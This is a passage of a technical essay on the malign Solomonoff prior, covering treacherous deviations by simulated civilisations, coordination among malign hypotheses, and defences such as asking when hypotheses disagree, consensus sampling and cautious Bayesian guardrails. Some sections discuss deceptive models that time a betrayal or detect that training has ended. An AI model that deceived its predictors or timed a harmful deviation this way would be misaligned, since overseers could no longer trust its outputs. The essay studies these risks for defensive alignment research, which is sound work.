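The simulators can also give more probability to some users than others. If they give a quarter of it to one user with an especially important decision, they lose only 2 bits on that user's identifying string instead of 10, and the malign odds for that user are 2^18, or about 262,000 to 1. Xu suggests that they would also favour users on whose universal machine the simulators' own universe has a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, so ignoring all the others would gain the simulators 20 to 30 bits. Xu says that choosing the universal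 machine at random might remove this advantage if the choice depended on historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate.

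## Would simulators deviate, and could they choose the moment?

The estimates so far add a few bits for the decision to deviate, as if any civilisation that decided to deviate could do so. Cohen doubted this in 2021, because agents inside a program cannot see what it outputs, do not know which of their actions affect the output, and might end their own world by making the program err.

### What the agents can know about the output

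Cohen pictured the universal machine as a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by following a fixed table of instructions. The machine computes the agents' universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. It never reads the output tape, so the symbols there have no effect on the universe, and the agents could not find any trace of them however long they studied their physics.

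The output instructions are also independent of the instructions that run the universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine computes the same universe and writes a 0. Cohen's example has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even agents who had worked out all the other rules would face 3^80 (about 10^38) equally likely sets of output instructions. They might build a beacon at the centre of their universe, but the output instructions need not give that place any special role.

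Cohen granted that the agents could infer something about the user's world. If they exist because someone is using their program to predict, its output must have matched some stream of data there. But a much simpler program could have produced a simple signal, so a program that still has a lot of weight probably takes its output from something complicated in the agents' world. To change that output, the agents would have to reshape the most complicated features of their society, which everyone else there also cares about. In Cohen's example, someone who wants to convince possible watchers that virtue is rewarded and that nuclear waste is cheap to store would do best to make both true in their own world.

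### Cheap attempts on many channels

Christiano replied with a story about a civilisation that discovers a 22-state Turing machine that describes its physics. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to the possibility that someone is using this machine to make predictions. It lists the ways a short program might extract bits from its universe, and sends its chosen sequence through every channel it can control with little effort. It might stage particle collisions at energies that never occur naturally, arrange star-sized clumps of matter, or build vast numbers of cameras. It can do all this without knowing whether any of it worked, and it never finds out.

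Christiano conceded that any single guess about the output rule is probably wrong, but hardly any output rules read a given camera on Earth either. In his made-up figures, one rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, and one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would have an advantage of 400 bits, minus the bits needed to pick out this user's data. The comparison seems right. The agents' ignorance of the output rule matters only if it adds more bits to their program than an honest program needs to find the camera.

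Christiano also addressed the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the user has already seen a thousand bits, and the simulators want the next prediction to be a 1. They send all thousand bits followed by a 1, using one frequency of light for 1s and another for 0s. A program that reads the frequencies backwards gets the first thousand bits wrong too, so it has no weight left. The programs that still have weight output the last bit as intended. Cohen later accepted that the agents' uncertainty was not quite total, since writing a string somewhere in their world makes it a little more likely to appear in the output. He still thought their control would be extremely imprecise.

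The method requires simulators to control the output from its first bit. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the worry that the simplest channels start at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone is alive to control them. Xu answers that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a program needs few extra bits to start reading late. Other channels may run too fast. A program might read a cell at every tick of the universe's clock, while the universe's inhabitants need many ticks to compute one prediction. They could compute the whole sequence in advance and broadcast it later, but if their physics makes it impossible to change a cell that quickly, they would have to use a slower channel, which may take more bits to specify.

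The resources a civilisation expects to use also depend on how often it makes an attempt. Christiano suggested that it could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise ignore the matter. This cuts its expected use of resources by 99% and its weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Cohen objected that rational agents don't behave like this. Someone choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 does not flip a coin and then act as if the gamble were sure to yield 1. Christiano replied that randomising is only one available strategy, and that agents who look for the best one will do at least as well.

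How much the 1% strategy helps the simulators depends on their initial odds. If the odds favor the malign hypothesis by a million to one, a hundredfold cut leaves them at 10,000 to 1, and the false answer still gets 99.99% of the probability. If they start at 1,023 to 1, the cut leaves about 10 to 1, or 91%. But if they start at one in a thousand, the probability of the false answer falls about a hundredfold, as do the resources used, so the simulators gain no extra influence per unit of resources.

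### Whether a deviation ends the simulation

Cohen argued that even if the agents can control the output, most of them would want to keep it accurate. If a predictor runs their program only as long as it predicts well, a false prediction would end their world. A faction that wants to keep the world running should have far more support than one that would end it for an uncertain benefit elsewhere. This is why Cohen's estimates include 5 bits for deviating. He guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to match the user's data would do so in order to survive.

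If many universes have similar weights, these cautious civilisations protect the user, because 31/32 of the simulators' weight is on the correct answer and only about 3% is on the false one. If a single universe has most of the weight, 31/32 is only the chance that its simulators give the correct answer.

According to Cohen, Christiano considered the fear of being switched off bad metaphysics. This seems right for an idealised inductor, because a program that errs loses its weight without anyone stopping a computation. The same universe also appears in many programs with different output rules, and a false message on one channel affects only the programs that read that channel. Cohen's argument is stronger for a physical machine that deletes failed programs to save memory. Even then, the agents' world would end when the user lost interest in the predictions, so accuracy would prolong it only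 for a limited time.

Simulators might also abstain because deviating takes too much computing power. They have to find the users, work out which decisions matter and reproduce the users' data. Xu notes that they could spend the same computing power on things they value directly, but replies that the amount needed is largely fixed, while they could influence many universes. They would need much more if the predictions depended on exact historical details. Christiano thought this might protect the prior on real data, but he also pointed out that only simulators in some very large universes need to be able to spare the computing power.

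A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests an easier way for simulators to get data. The user's distant descendants might become simulators, and they could reuse the records of what the inductor had seen. They would also know which decisions had turned out to be important.

### Reasoning about an uncomputable predictor

Simulators cannot run a Solomonoff inductor, however long they are willing to wait, and nostalgebraist bases an objection on this. They can simulate universes whose inhabitants use a computable approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, because its users would not want to wait for a hypothesis to simulate billions of irrelevant galaxies. The simulators' own program is extremely slow, so it would have almost no weight in that approximation. The only predictor they can influence is therefore the ideal one,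 and they can't work out what it will do.

Timing is also a problem. Suppose the simulators run a universe in which someone uses an approximate inductor, and that inductor runs the simulators' own program. The inner copy of their world always lags behind the original, because their machine must also compute everything around the copy. By the time they see the copy produce the output that the user reads, they have long since produced that output themselves and can't change it.

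Most of the replies deny that simulators need such a detailed simulation. One commenter compared them to ten experts who advise a government. Each can guess which signals the government will trust, and use them, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. When another commenter objected that the other nine will do the same, the first answered that this is an ordinary game, which some people play better than others. A chess program faces a similar regress, since it must consider an opponent who is considering it. It can still play well with a crude model of the deeper levels, even one in which the players move at random.

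nostalgebraist was not convinced that small errors in such a model stay small. Physicists sometimes ignore a tiny effect and get almost the right answer, but in other problems the tiny effect changes the whole solution. The thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing is an example. If each level of simulation contains a cruder approximation than the last, the errors might fade out or might take over, and nobody in the discussion had a model that could settle which.

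Some commenters suggested reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets programs reason about one another without contradiction by allowing random answers. This removes the paradox, but the oracle's answers may then carry no information. If the simulators always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, for example, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. A defender of the malign-prior argument replied that most situations are less adversarial, and that if only 2 out of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the oracle's prediction, the prediction supplies 99 bits of information. The critic answered that nothing determines which of the two actions the oracle would pick, and asked for a formal model.

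For the inductor in the theorem, simulators may need less than nostalgebraist supposes. The theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. Simulators who find a program for that process can predict the user's observations as well as the true hypothesis does, without computing any of the inductor's forecasts. They cannot compute their own posterior weight, so they would not know whether the inductor would give a false answer a probability of 99.9% or one in a million. Deviating is therefore a gamble, but this is only a weak reason to abstain, because they gain nothing from weight they never use.

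The assumption is less likely to hold once the user acts on the forecasts, because later data may then depend on uncomputable numbers. But this problem affects the honest program as much as the malign one.

It is harder to say who the victims would be. nostalgebraist pointed out that users and simulators may both be inhabitants of programs trying to work out where they are. They would all be better off if nobody manipulated anyone, so they might conclude that they should leave the prior alone. Xu describes a similar outcome in which nobody trusts or uses the universal prior, so there is nothing to gain by manipulating it. Both arguments fail if some users are naive. Xu's example is a universe with so much computing power that its inhabitants can act on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody thinks of it.

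### Pivotal moments and restarted simulations

Simulators who can deviate must still choose when to do so. Wyeth's argument that the inductor gradually stops expecting an intervention relies on pivotal moments having short descriptions. But almost any step among the first million can be described in little more than 20 bits, plus some overhead. So for a user who asks one question a day, the argument does very little to rule out an intervention in the first 2,700 years.

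The simulators' weight can also fall very slowly. Suppose it is spread over the possible moments of intervention, with the nth moment's share proportional to 1/(n(log₂ n)²), which roughly imitates a preference for short descriptions. After a thousand uneventful moments, another 999,000 would only halve the remaining weight. But the chance that these simulators intervene at the next moment is about one in 7,000 after a thousand moments, and one in 14 million after a million. The inductor can therefore keep non-negligible weight on simulators as a group while hardly changing its forecast at a typical moment.

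This protection depends on the weight being spread across programs that deviate at different moments. If one short program has most of the weight and its inhabitants have chosen to deviate at the millionth moment, the 999,999 uneventful moments before it are no evidence against them.

In reply to Wyeth, Dai imagines two universes with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. The user lives in one, and a civilisation in the other builds a trillion physical reconstructions of the user's world, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. A program for any one reconstruction must specify the laws, the starting conditions and a location, just as a program for the real world must. Dai concludes that the reconstructions greatly outweigh the original, and says that restarting the simulations then preserves this advantage.

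The trillion copies add less weight than this suggests. Every copy has a different location, and the weights of all possible locations sum to at most one. A trillion is about 2^40, so a trillion copies that each take 70 bits to locate have about the same total weight as a single copy that takes 30 bits. In the comments on Wyeth's post, someone, apparently Wyeth, also says that a civilisation running a trillion simulations does not get a trillion times the weight of one running a single simulation.

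Restarting cannot add weight either, because the population bound already covers simulations that start later. Suppose the malign odds are 1,023 to 1, and the simulators divide their weight equally among a thousand moments by restarting after each intervention. The false answer then gets a probability of 0.1% at the first moment, stays below 1% for the first 900, and reaches 50% only at the last. If the simulators had instead put all their weight on a single moment of their choice, the false answer would have got 99.9% at that moment. Restarting lets them keep some influence for longer, but it reduces their influence at every earlier moment.

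If the simulators restart a simulation, a program that reads its output must also reproduce the user's old data, because it has to output the whole sequence from the first bit. It must either read a copy that replays the entire history or switch from one copy to another at the right time. Specifying the switch takes extra bits unless the simulators arrange their output so that a simple rule continues from one copy to the next.

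Dai's claim is more plausible as a claim about counting observers. If the civilisation always has a trillion up-to-date copies running, then at any time most people with the user's memories live in a simulation. Someone who considered themselves equally likely to be any of these people would never become less suspicious, but a Solomonoff inductor does not count people in this way.

### Simulators with opposed aims

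Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision in different directions. Xu considers the objection that their efforts would cancel out, and that they would foresee this and not bother trying. Xu's main reply is that a single simple universe may have most of the weight. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, and perhaps few of those with enough weight care about any particular decision.

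Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, the forecast would still be wrong. Suppose the right answer is certainly "yes", and each of 100 malign hypotheses has as much weight as the truth. If half of them predict "yes" and half predict "no", the inductor gives "no" a probability of 50/101, or nearly one half. The user loses an almost certain answer even though the simulators gain nothing on average.

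If the 100 civilisations foresee this deadlock, Xu suggests that each could exert influence with a probability of 1%, and so expect a hundredth of the available resources. But if all 100 predict the user's data and randomise only at the decisive moment, those that hold back still predict the truth and outweigh a lone deviator by about a hundred to one. Randomising works better if each civilisation does it at the outset to decide whether to predict this user at all, because those that stay out have no weight by the time the question arrives.

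| What the 100 civilisations do | Probability given to the false answer |
|---|---|
| Half push each way | 49.5% |
| All predict faithfully, then one deviates | 1% |
| Only one predicts this user, and it deviates | 50% |
| All give the same false answer | 99% |

Randomising also doesn't guarantee that exactly one civilisation acts. If 100 civilisations each act with an independent probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none acts, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

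The simulators would do best to agree on a single false answer that serves a compromise among their aims. They cannot talk to one another, so each would have to work out what the others would accept and act on that, which philosophers call acausal trade. Xu thinks this might be possible. Christiano expects it, though he describes his confidence as a minority view. Wyeth counts coordination among the obstacles, but adds that the simulators may share enough values to push forecasts in the same direction without agreeing to.

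In another exchange, a critic told Christiano that competition would leave each civilisation with too little influence to justify the resources required. Christiano answered that if few civilisations manipulate the prior, each of them can gain a lot, so more will join until manipulators have most of the weight.

This is a good reply to the claim that crowding would keep the prior safe, but it does not show that manipulators can reach a majority. A civilisation that joins brings only the weight its program already has. If every capable civilisation took part and the malign odds were still one in a million, no others could join to raise them.

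## The view that a predictor should ask when its hypotheses disagree

When a malign hypothesis with odds of 1,023 to 1 gives a false answer, the true hypothesis still gives the right one, but has too little weight in the average to affect the forecast. A predictor that checked whether plausible hypotheses disagreed, instead of just averaging them, could ask a person before acting. Cohen and colleagues designed such a system for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Its main disadvantage is that it may have to ask very often.

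### How the imitator decides when to ask

Each of the imitator's hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next. At every step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it.

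For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns it, and takes the action with that probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose, and uses the choice to update the weights.

Suppose the demonstrator picks actions A and B with equal probability, and the imitator keeps the true hypothesis and a rival that gives A 90% and B 10%. The imitator takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, which is 50% for A and 10% for B, and asks the remaining 40% of the time. When asked, the demonstrator picks each action half the time, which brings the totals to 70% for A and 30% for B. While the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own with more than the true probability,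 so if it asks with probability θ, no action's total probability can be more than 1 + θ times its true probability.

A malign hypothesis that gives a harmful action a probability of one therefore cannot make the imitator take that action if the true hypothesis gives it a probability of zero. The lowest probability is then zero, and the imitator asks instead. This holds even when the odds favor the malign hypothesis over the true one by 1,023 to 1, provided α is no more than 1/1,024, so that the true hypothesis stays on the list.

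A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described what can happen if α is too large. Suppose there are ten billion hypotheses with equal weight and α is 1/10,000. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, almost certainly not including the true one. If all the false hypotheses predict faithfully until the same moment and then agree on killing the demonstrator, the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking. Later queries get no answer, so the imitator learns to imitate a demonstrator who does nothing. Cohen replied that α must be small enough for the imitator to keep the true hypothesis.

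### The theorem on unlikely events

The true hypothesis stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. With α set to a hundredth of w, this is 99%. The rest of the guarantee depends on how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

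The sum is finite, so queries become rarer over time, though they may never stop.

The main theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator chose every action. Let p be the probability of such an event within T steps. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that the event happens and the true hypothesis has stayed on the list throughout is at most

$$\frac{T^2 s}{\left(\ln\frac{T^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{T^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

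This limit approaches zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. If w is 1/1,024, α is a hundredth of w, and there are two actions, then s is about 5 × 10^19. In that case, even for a single step, the limit is below one only if p is less than about 10^−1,600,000.

A cruder bound is much tighter for runs of ordinary length. The factor of 1 + θ is at most 2 at each step, so the event's probability is at most 2^T times p. With the same numbers, the theorem gives a tighter bound only after about 10^20 steps. The theorem shows that the imitator can be safe over an indefinitely long run, but it does not give a usable safety margin.

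The theorem has three assumptions. The true model of the demonstrator must be among the hypotheses. The designers must set α well below that model's starting weight, which they don't know and which Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

Since α has to shrink along with w, s grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving the truth's starting weight makes s about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether it is avoidable. They suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it starts to act, because this usually eliminates many rivals and raises the truth's weight.

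The system can ask far less often than the bound allows. In a simulation, Cohen and colleagues had it imitate a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times per run, even though s is about 2 × 10^50 for this example, and no client quit. But none of the hypotheses was malign, so the simulation does not show how many queries simulators could force.

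### Kosoy's threshold rule

Under the same post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simpler rule whose number of queries is easy to calculate. Every hypothesis gives a definite answer, 0 or 1. The malign hypotheses start with a total weight of at most ε. The truth has a weight of at least δ, so the predictor can discard any hypothesis with less weight. Kosoy also assumes that a predictor with only honest hypotheses would be safe, and that asking never does harm.

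Let p₀ be the total starting weight of the hypotheses that have made no errors so far and now predict 0, and let p₁ be the corresponding weight for 1. The predictor answers 0 if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or if p₁ is zero. It answers 1 in the reverse case, and otherwise it asks. Malign hypotheses can't change an answer under this rule, because removing them all would lower p₀ by at most ε, and the remaining hypotheses would still give more weight to 0 than to 1.

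The predictor asks only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε. If their sum is p, the larger is at most (p + ε)/2. The person's answer eliminates one side, so the remaining weight p′ satisfies

$$p'-\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{p-\varepsilon}{2}$$

Each query therefore at least halves the excess over ε. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after about log₂(1/ε) queries it is at most 2ε. No more than 2ε/δ hypotheses can then remain, since each weighs at least δ, and every further query eliminates at least one. The total is at most about

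$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

or, leaving out the constant factor as Kosoy does, log(1/ε) + ε/δ. The logarithm comes from queries on which a large share of the weight is wrong. The ratio comes from queries on which perhaps only one hypothesis is wrong.

If δ is 2^−100 and the malign odds are 1,023 to 1, ε is about 2^−90. The predictor needs about 90 queries to eliminate most of the ordinary false hypotheses. If only the truth and the malign hypotheses then remain, it may need up to 1,023 more queries.

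### Ten errors or a thousand queries

Christiano gave an example in which so many queries seem unavoidable. A user has N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the true hypothesis objects. On each of the other decisions, a single false hypothesis objects and the rest are right. The user does not know which decision is dangerous.

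Every decision therefore looks the same, because in each one a single hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Following the majority would be right on every decision except one, where the error would be catastrophic. The user has to ask each time, and each answer may eliminate only one hypothesis, so the number of queries can be proportional to 1/w. The plain average's number of errors depends only on the logarithm of 1/w.

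With total malign weight fixed at 1,023 times the truth's, the number of queries depends on how the malign hypotheses time their deviations:

| How the malign hypotheses deviate | Wrong answers from the plain average | Queries under Kosoy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1 |
| In ten groups, each half of the weight that remains | up to 10 | 10 |
| One at a time, with 1,023 equal hypotheses | at most 1 | 1,023 |

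If the hypotheses that deviate all do so at once, a single query prevents a confident error. If they deviate one at a time, the plain average hardly errs, and nearly all of the 1,023 queries turn out to be unnecessary. The predictor can't tell in advance which case it is in.

Letting the predictor make a few errors greatly reduces the number of queries. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, studies predictors that may answer "I don't know". With 1,024 hypotheses, a predictor that must never err may need 1,023 such answers, while one that follows the majority needs none but may err ten times. If the predictor may err once, about 45 such answers are enough. A basic version of the method asks whenever the minority contains at least 32 hypotheses, so each query eliminates at least 32. Otherwise it follows the majority, and if the majority is wrong,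 fewer than 32 hypotheses remain. But this version would follow the majority when the true hypothesis disagrees with 1,023 malign ones, so the one permitted error could be the treacherous deviation.

A predictor that follows only its single best hypothesis has a similar problem, because each error may eliminate only that hypothesis. Cohen pointed out that if the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/N, the predictor may have to eliminate nearly N others first. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that such a predictor's total error is finite but can be exponentially larger than that of a predictor that averages the hypotheses, even if every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias.

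A predictor must ask more often when outcomes involve chance, because one answer may not refute a hypothesis that is only slightly wrong. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow as the square of ε/δ for demonstrators who act partly at random. At odds of 1,023 to 1, that square is about a million. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) bounds the number of "don't know" answers from a predictor with a finite number of probabilistic hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, a tolerance of 0.1 on the forecast and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 1.2 million, up to a constant factor.

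### The dispute over the ratio

Whether a thousand queries is realistic depends on ε/δ. If that ratio is 2^100 or more, as Christiano thought possible, the queries could take about 4 × 10^22 years or longer at one per second.

Cohen expected far fewer queries, partly because he thought malign programs were longer than the true one. He also argued that most rival hypotheses would be eliminated quickly. If the demonstrator's first output is a particular paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the true one will probably have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates a constant fraction of the remaining rivals, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

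Christiano agreed that this would hold for a while, but said it must end if there are any malign hypotheses, because competent simulators don't fail on ordinary data. Cohen answered that by then the true hypothesis would have to outlast only the malign ones, so its tiny starting weight would no longer matter.

He also noted that the number of malign hypotheses matters more than their weight, since a single one with a thousand times the truth's weight takes only one query to eliminate. Christiano replied that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there must be about 2^100 malign programs shorter than the truth, because the spare bits can contain anything. This is correct, but programs that differ only in meaningless bits make the same predictions, so one query eliminates them all. The spare bits increase the number of queries only if they affect when the simulators deviate.

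That raises the question of whether simulators would spread out their deviations. Christiano argued that people will answer only a limited number of queries. Suppose they answer a billion, and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. Then at least one of the two billion best opportunities to deviate must have at most a one-half chance of a query. The simulators should therefore be able to do at least half as much harm as a deviation at the two-billionth best opportunity would.

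Cohen replied that the predictor doesn't choose in advance when to ask. A malign hypothesis that deviates causes the query that eliminates it, so its simulators gain nothing. The deviation does help other malign hypotheses by using up people's patience, but the simulators have no reason to make this sacrifice for them. If some moments are much better than others to deviate, many simulators will choose the same ones, and a single query will eliminate many hypotheses.

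Evan Hubinger thought the malign hypotheses might solve this coordination problem. Cohen doubted it, because each acts only once, cannot influence the others, and would benefit just as much from their sacrifices without making any itself.

Cohen's argument holds if people answer every query and never raise α. Simulators who expected this would have no reason to deviate, and if they never deviated, they would cause no queries. But if people would lose patience after a billion queries, Christiano's calculation applies again, and simulators who expected that would have a reason to wait.

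Kosoy hoped to reduce the ratio itself by changing the starting weights. Short programs for a universe's physics would still get more weight, but the rule for reading data out of the universe would come from a separate distribution that favours rules that are easy to compute. An honest hypothesis would then not lose weight for needing many bits to locate its camera. Christiano worried that simulators could exploit any remaining flaw in the weights. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect malign and true hypotheses about equally.

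Under different assumptions, asking can become rare without estimating the ratio. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that learns from a mentor, and they measure its success by its chance of never causing a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

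But they also assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a class simple enough to be learned in settings where errors are harmless, their algorithm comes as close as desired to the mentor's safety record, while its rate of asking falls to zero. The agent relies on similarity to past situations and does not weigh hypotheses about the world, so simulators have no weight with which to influence it. The similarity assumption is hardest to justify for a decision unlike any before it, which is the kind simulators would wait for.

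### Running many hypotheses, and waiting for an answer

A predictor can detect disagreement only if it runs more than one hypothesis. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so checking for disagreement might multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can still consider several plausible hypotheses. The simulators in a malign hypothesis do this themselves, since they understand both their own universe and the one they are trying to influence.

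In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski considers a version in which developers train a model many times and act only when all the copies agree. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, Demski suggests that about ten runs would be enough, but ten independent runs would include a safe model only 65% of the time. A 90% chance would take 22 runs. Demski also thinks the runs would be far from independent. If a training method tends to produce unsafe models, it probably does so in nearly every run.

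Demski also doubts the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. Cohen had argued that this assumption is realistic for imitation, because the imitator can be a bigger computer than the person it models. Demski's deliberately low estimate is that an exact copy of a brain would be one among 10^100 possibilities. Demski adds that any rougher model will sometimes predict worse than a lucky rival and may drop off the list. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an approximate model would be enough if it also gives bad events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

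Demski's most serious objection is that malign hypotheses control when the predictor asks. They could force a query when the person is likely to give a poor answer, or when a self-driving car has to swerve at once to avoid a crash. The developers also can't wait for the queries to stop before using the system, because a hypothesis may agree with the truth for an uncomputably long time before it first disagrees. Christiano also worried that many safe systems might stop and wait at the same moment.

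Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not cover these dangers, since it assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. Kosoy's rule also assumes that asking is safe, although Kosoy said this deserved scrutiny. The assumption seems reasonable for a system that recommends restaurants, but not for one that has to act within a second.

### Networks without error bounds

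Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a model that does well in training doesn't have goals of its own. Hubinger withdrew the objection after realising that the Bayesian learner was supposed to represent the training process, not the finished model. But he still thought most of the danger came from the differences between Bayesian learning and real training, which doesn't keep a set of competing hypotheses that includes the true one. Networks from the same training process also tend to behave alike, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

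Cohen acknowledged that the solution applied only to idealised Bayesian reasoning. He thought neural networks were a harder case because they have no error bounds, and suggested that learning algorithms with such bounds might be a safer basis for advanced AI.

Kosoy was more hopeful about neural networks and proposed training one to recognise its own uncertainty. The network would make predictions in many artificial worlds, where it could ask when unsure and would be penalised for confident errors. If the real world resembled a random draw from the same collection, a network with a good record in n artificial worlds would have roughly a 1/n chance of failing in the real one. Hubinger answered that a useful system would also need real data, which a deceptive model could use to detect that its training was over.

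*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a bound that applies to trained models. Its method needs no access to the models' inner workings, only the ability to draw outputs and calculate their probabilities. The method picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds even if nobody knows which models those are.

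Suppose one of three models almost always produces a program with a hidden flaw, and the other two do so one time in a million. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance that the method releases a flawed program is at most one in 100,000.

This partly answers Hubinger, but the bound is only useful if at least s of the models are safe on the request. The method would not protect against a flaw that all the models share. Even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same text, in which case the method usually gives no answer. The bound also applies to one request at a time, so the risk can accumulate over many requests.

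### Rejecting actions that might be harmful

A predictor can also use disagreement to reject an action without asking anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, so to be safe, the committee should act on the highest estimate of harm from any member whose theory is still plausible.

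They select the plausible hypotheses by the same rule the imitator uses. For example, if α is less than 1% of the true hypothesis's starting weight, there is at least a 99% chance that the highest estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. If that starting weight is 1/1,024, α must be less than about 1/100,000.

Suppose a proposed reactor is certain to fail, but a malign hypothesis with odds of 1,023 to 1 in its favor predicts that the reactor is safe. The average risk estimate is about 0.1%, so a rule that rejects any reactor with a risk above 1% would approve this one. The cautious estimate is 100%, so the same rule would reject the reactor if it used that estimate instead.

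In this approach, a more cautious rule rejects more actions instead of making more queries. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, in which too high a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to zero, as the guarantee requires, the rule prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a rule based on the plain average.

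Because of this caution, malign hypotheses could block useful actions by predicting that they would be catastrophic. The predictor never observes the results of actions it rejects, so these predictions would go untested. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a trained predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor itself forecasts that giving it would be sufficiently more dangerous than staying silent. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious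 harm would require many coordinated errors.

A treacherous deviation may need very few errors, perhaps one false answer and one false forecast of the harm it would do. The proof also defines harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior that the predictor learns to approximate. If simulators already had most of the weight in that posterior, a predictor could reproduce their false answer and false forecast and still be safe by the proof's standard.
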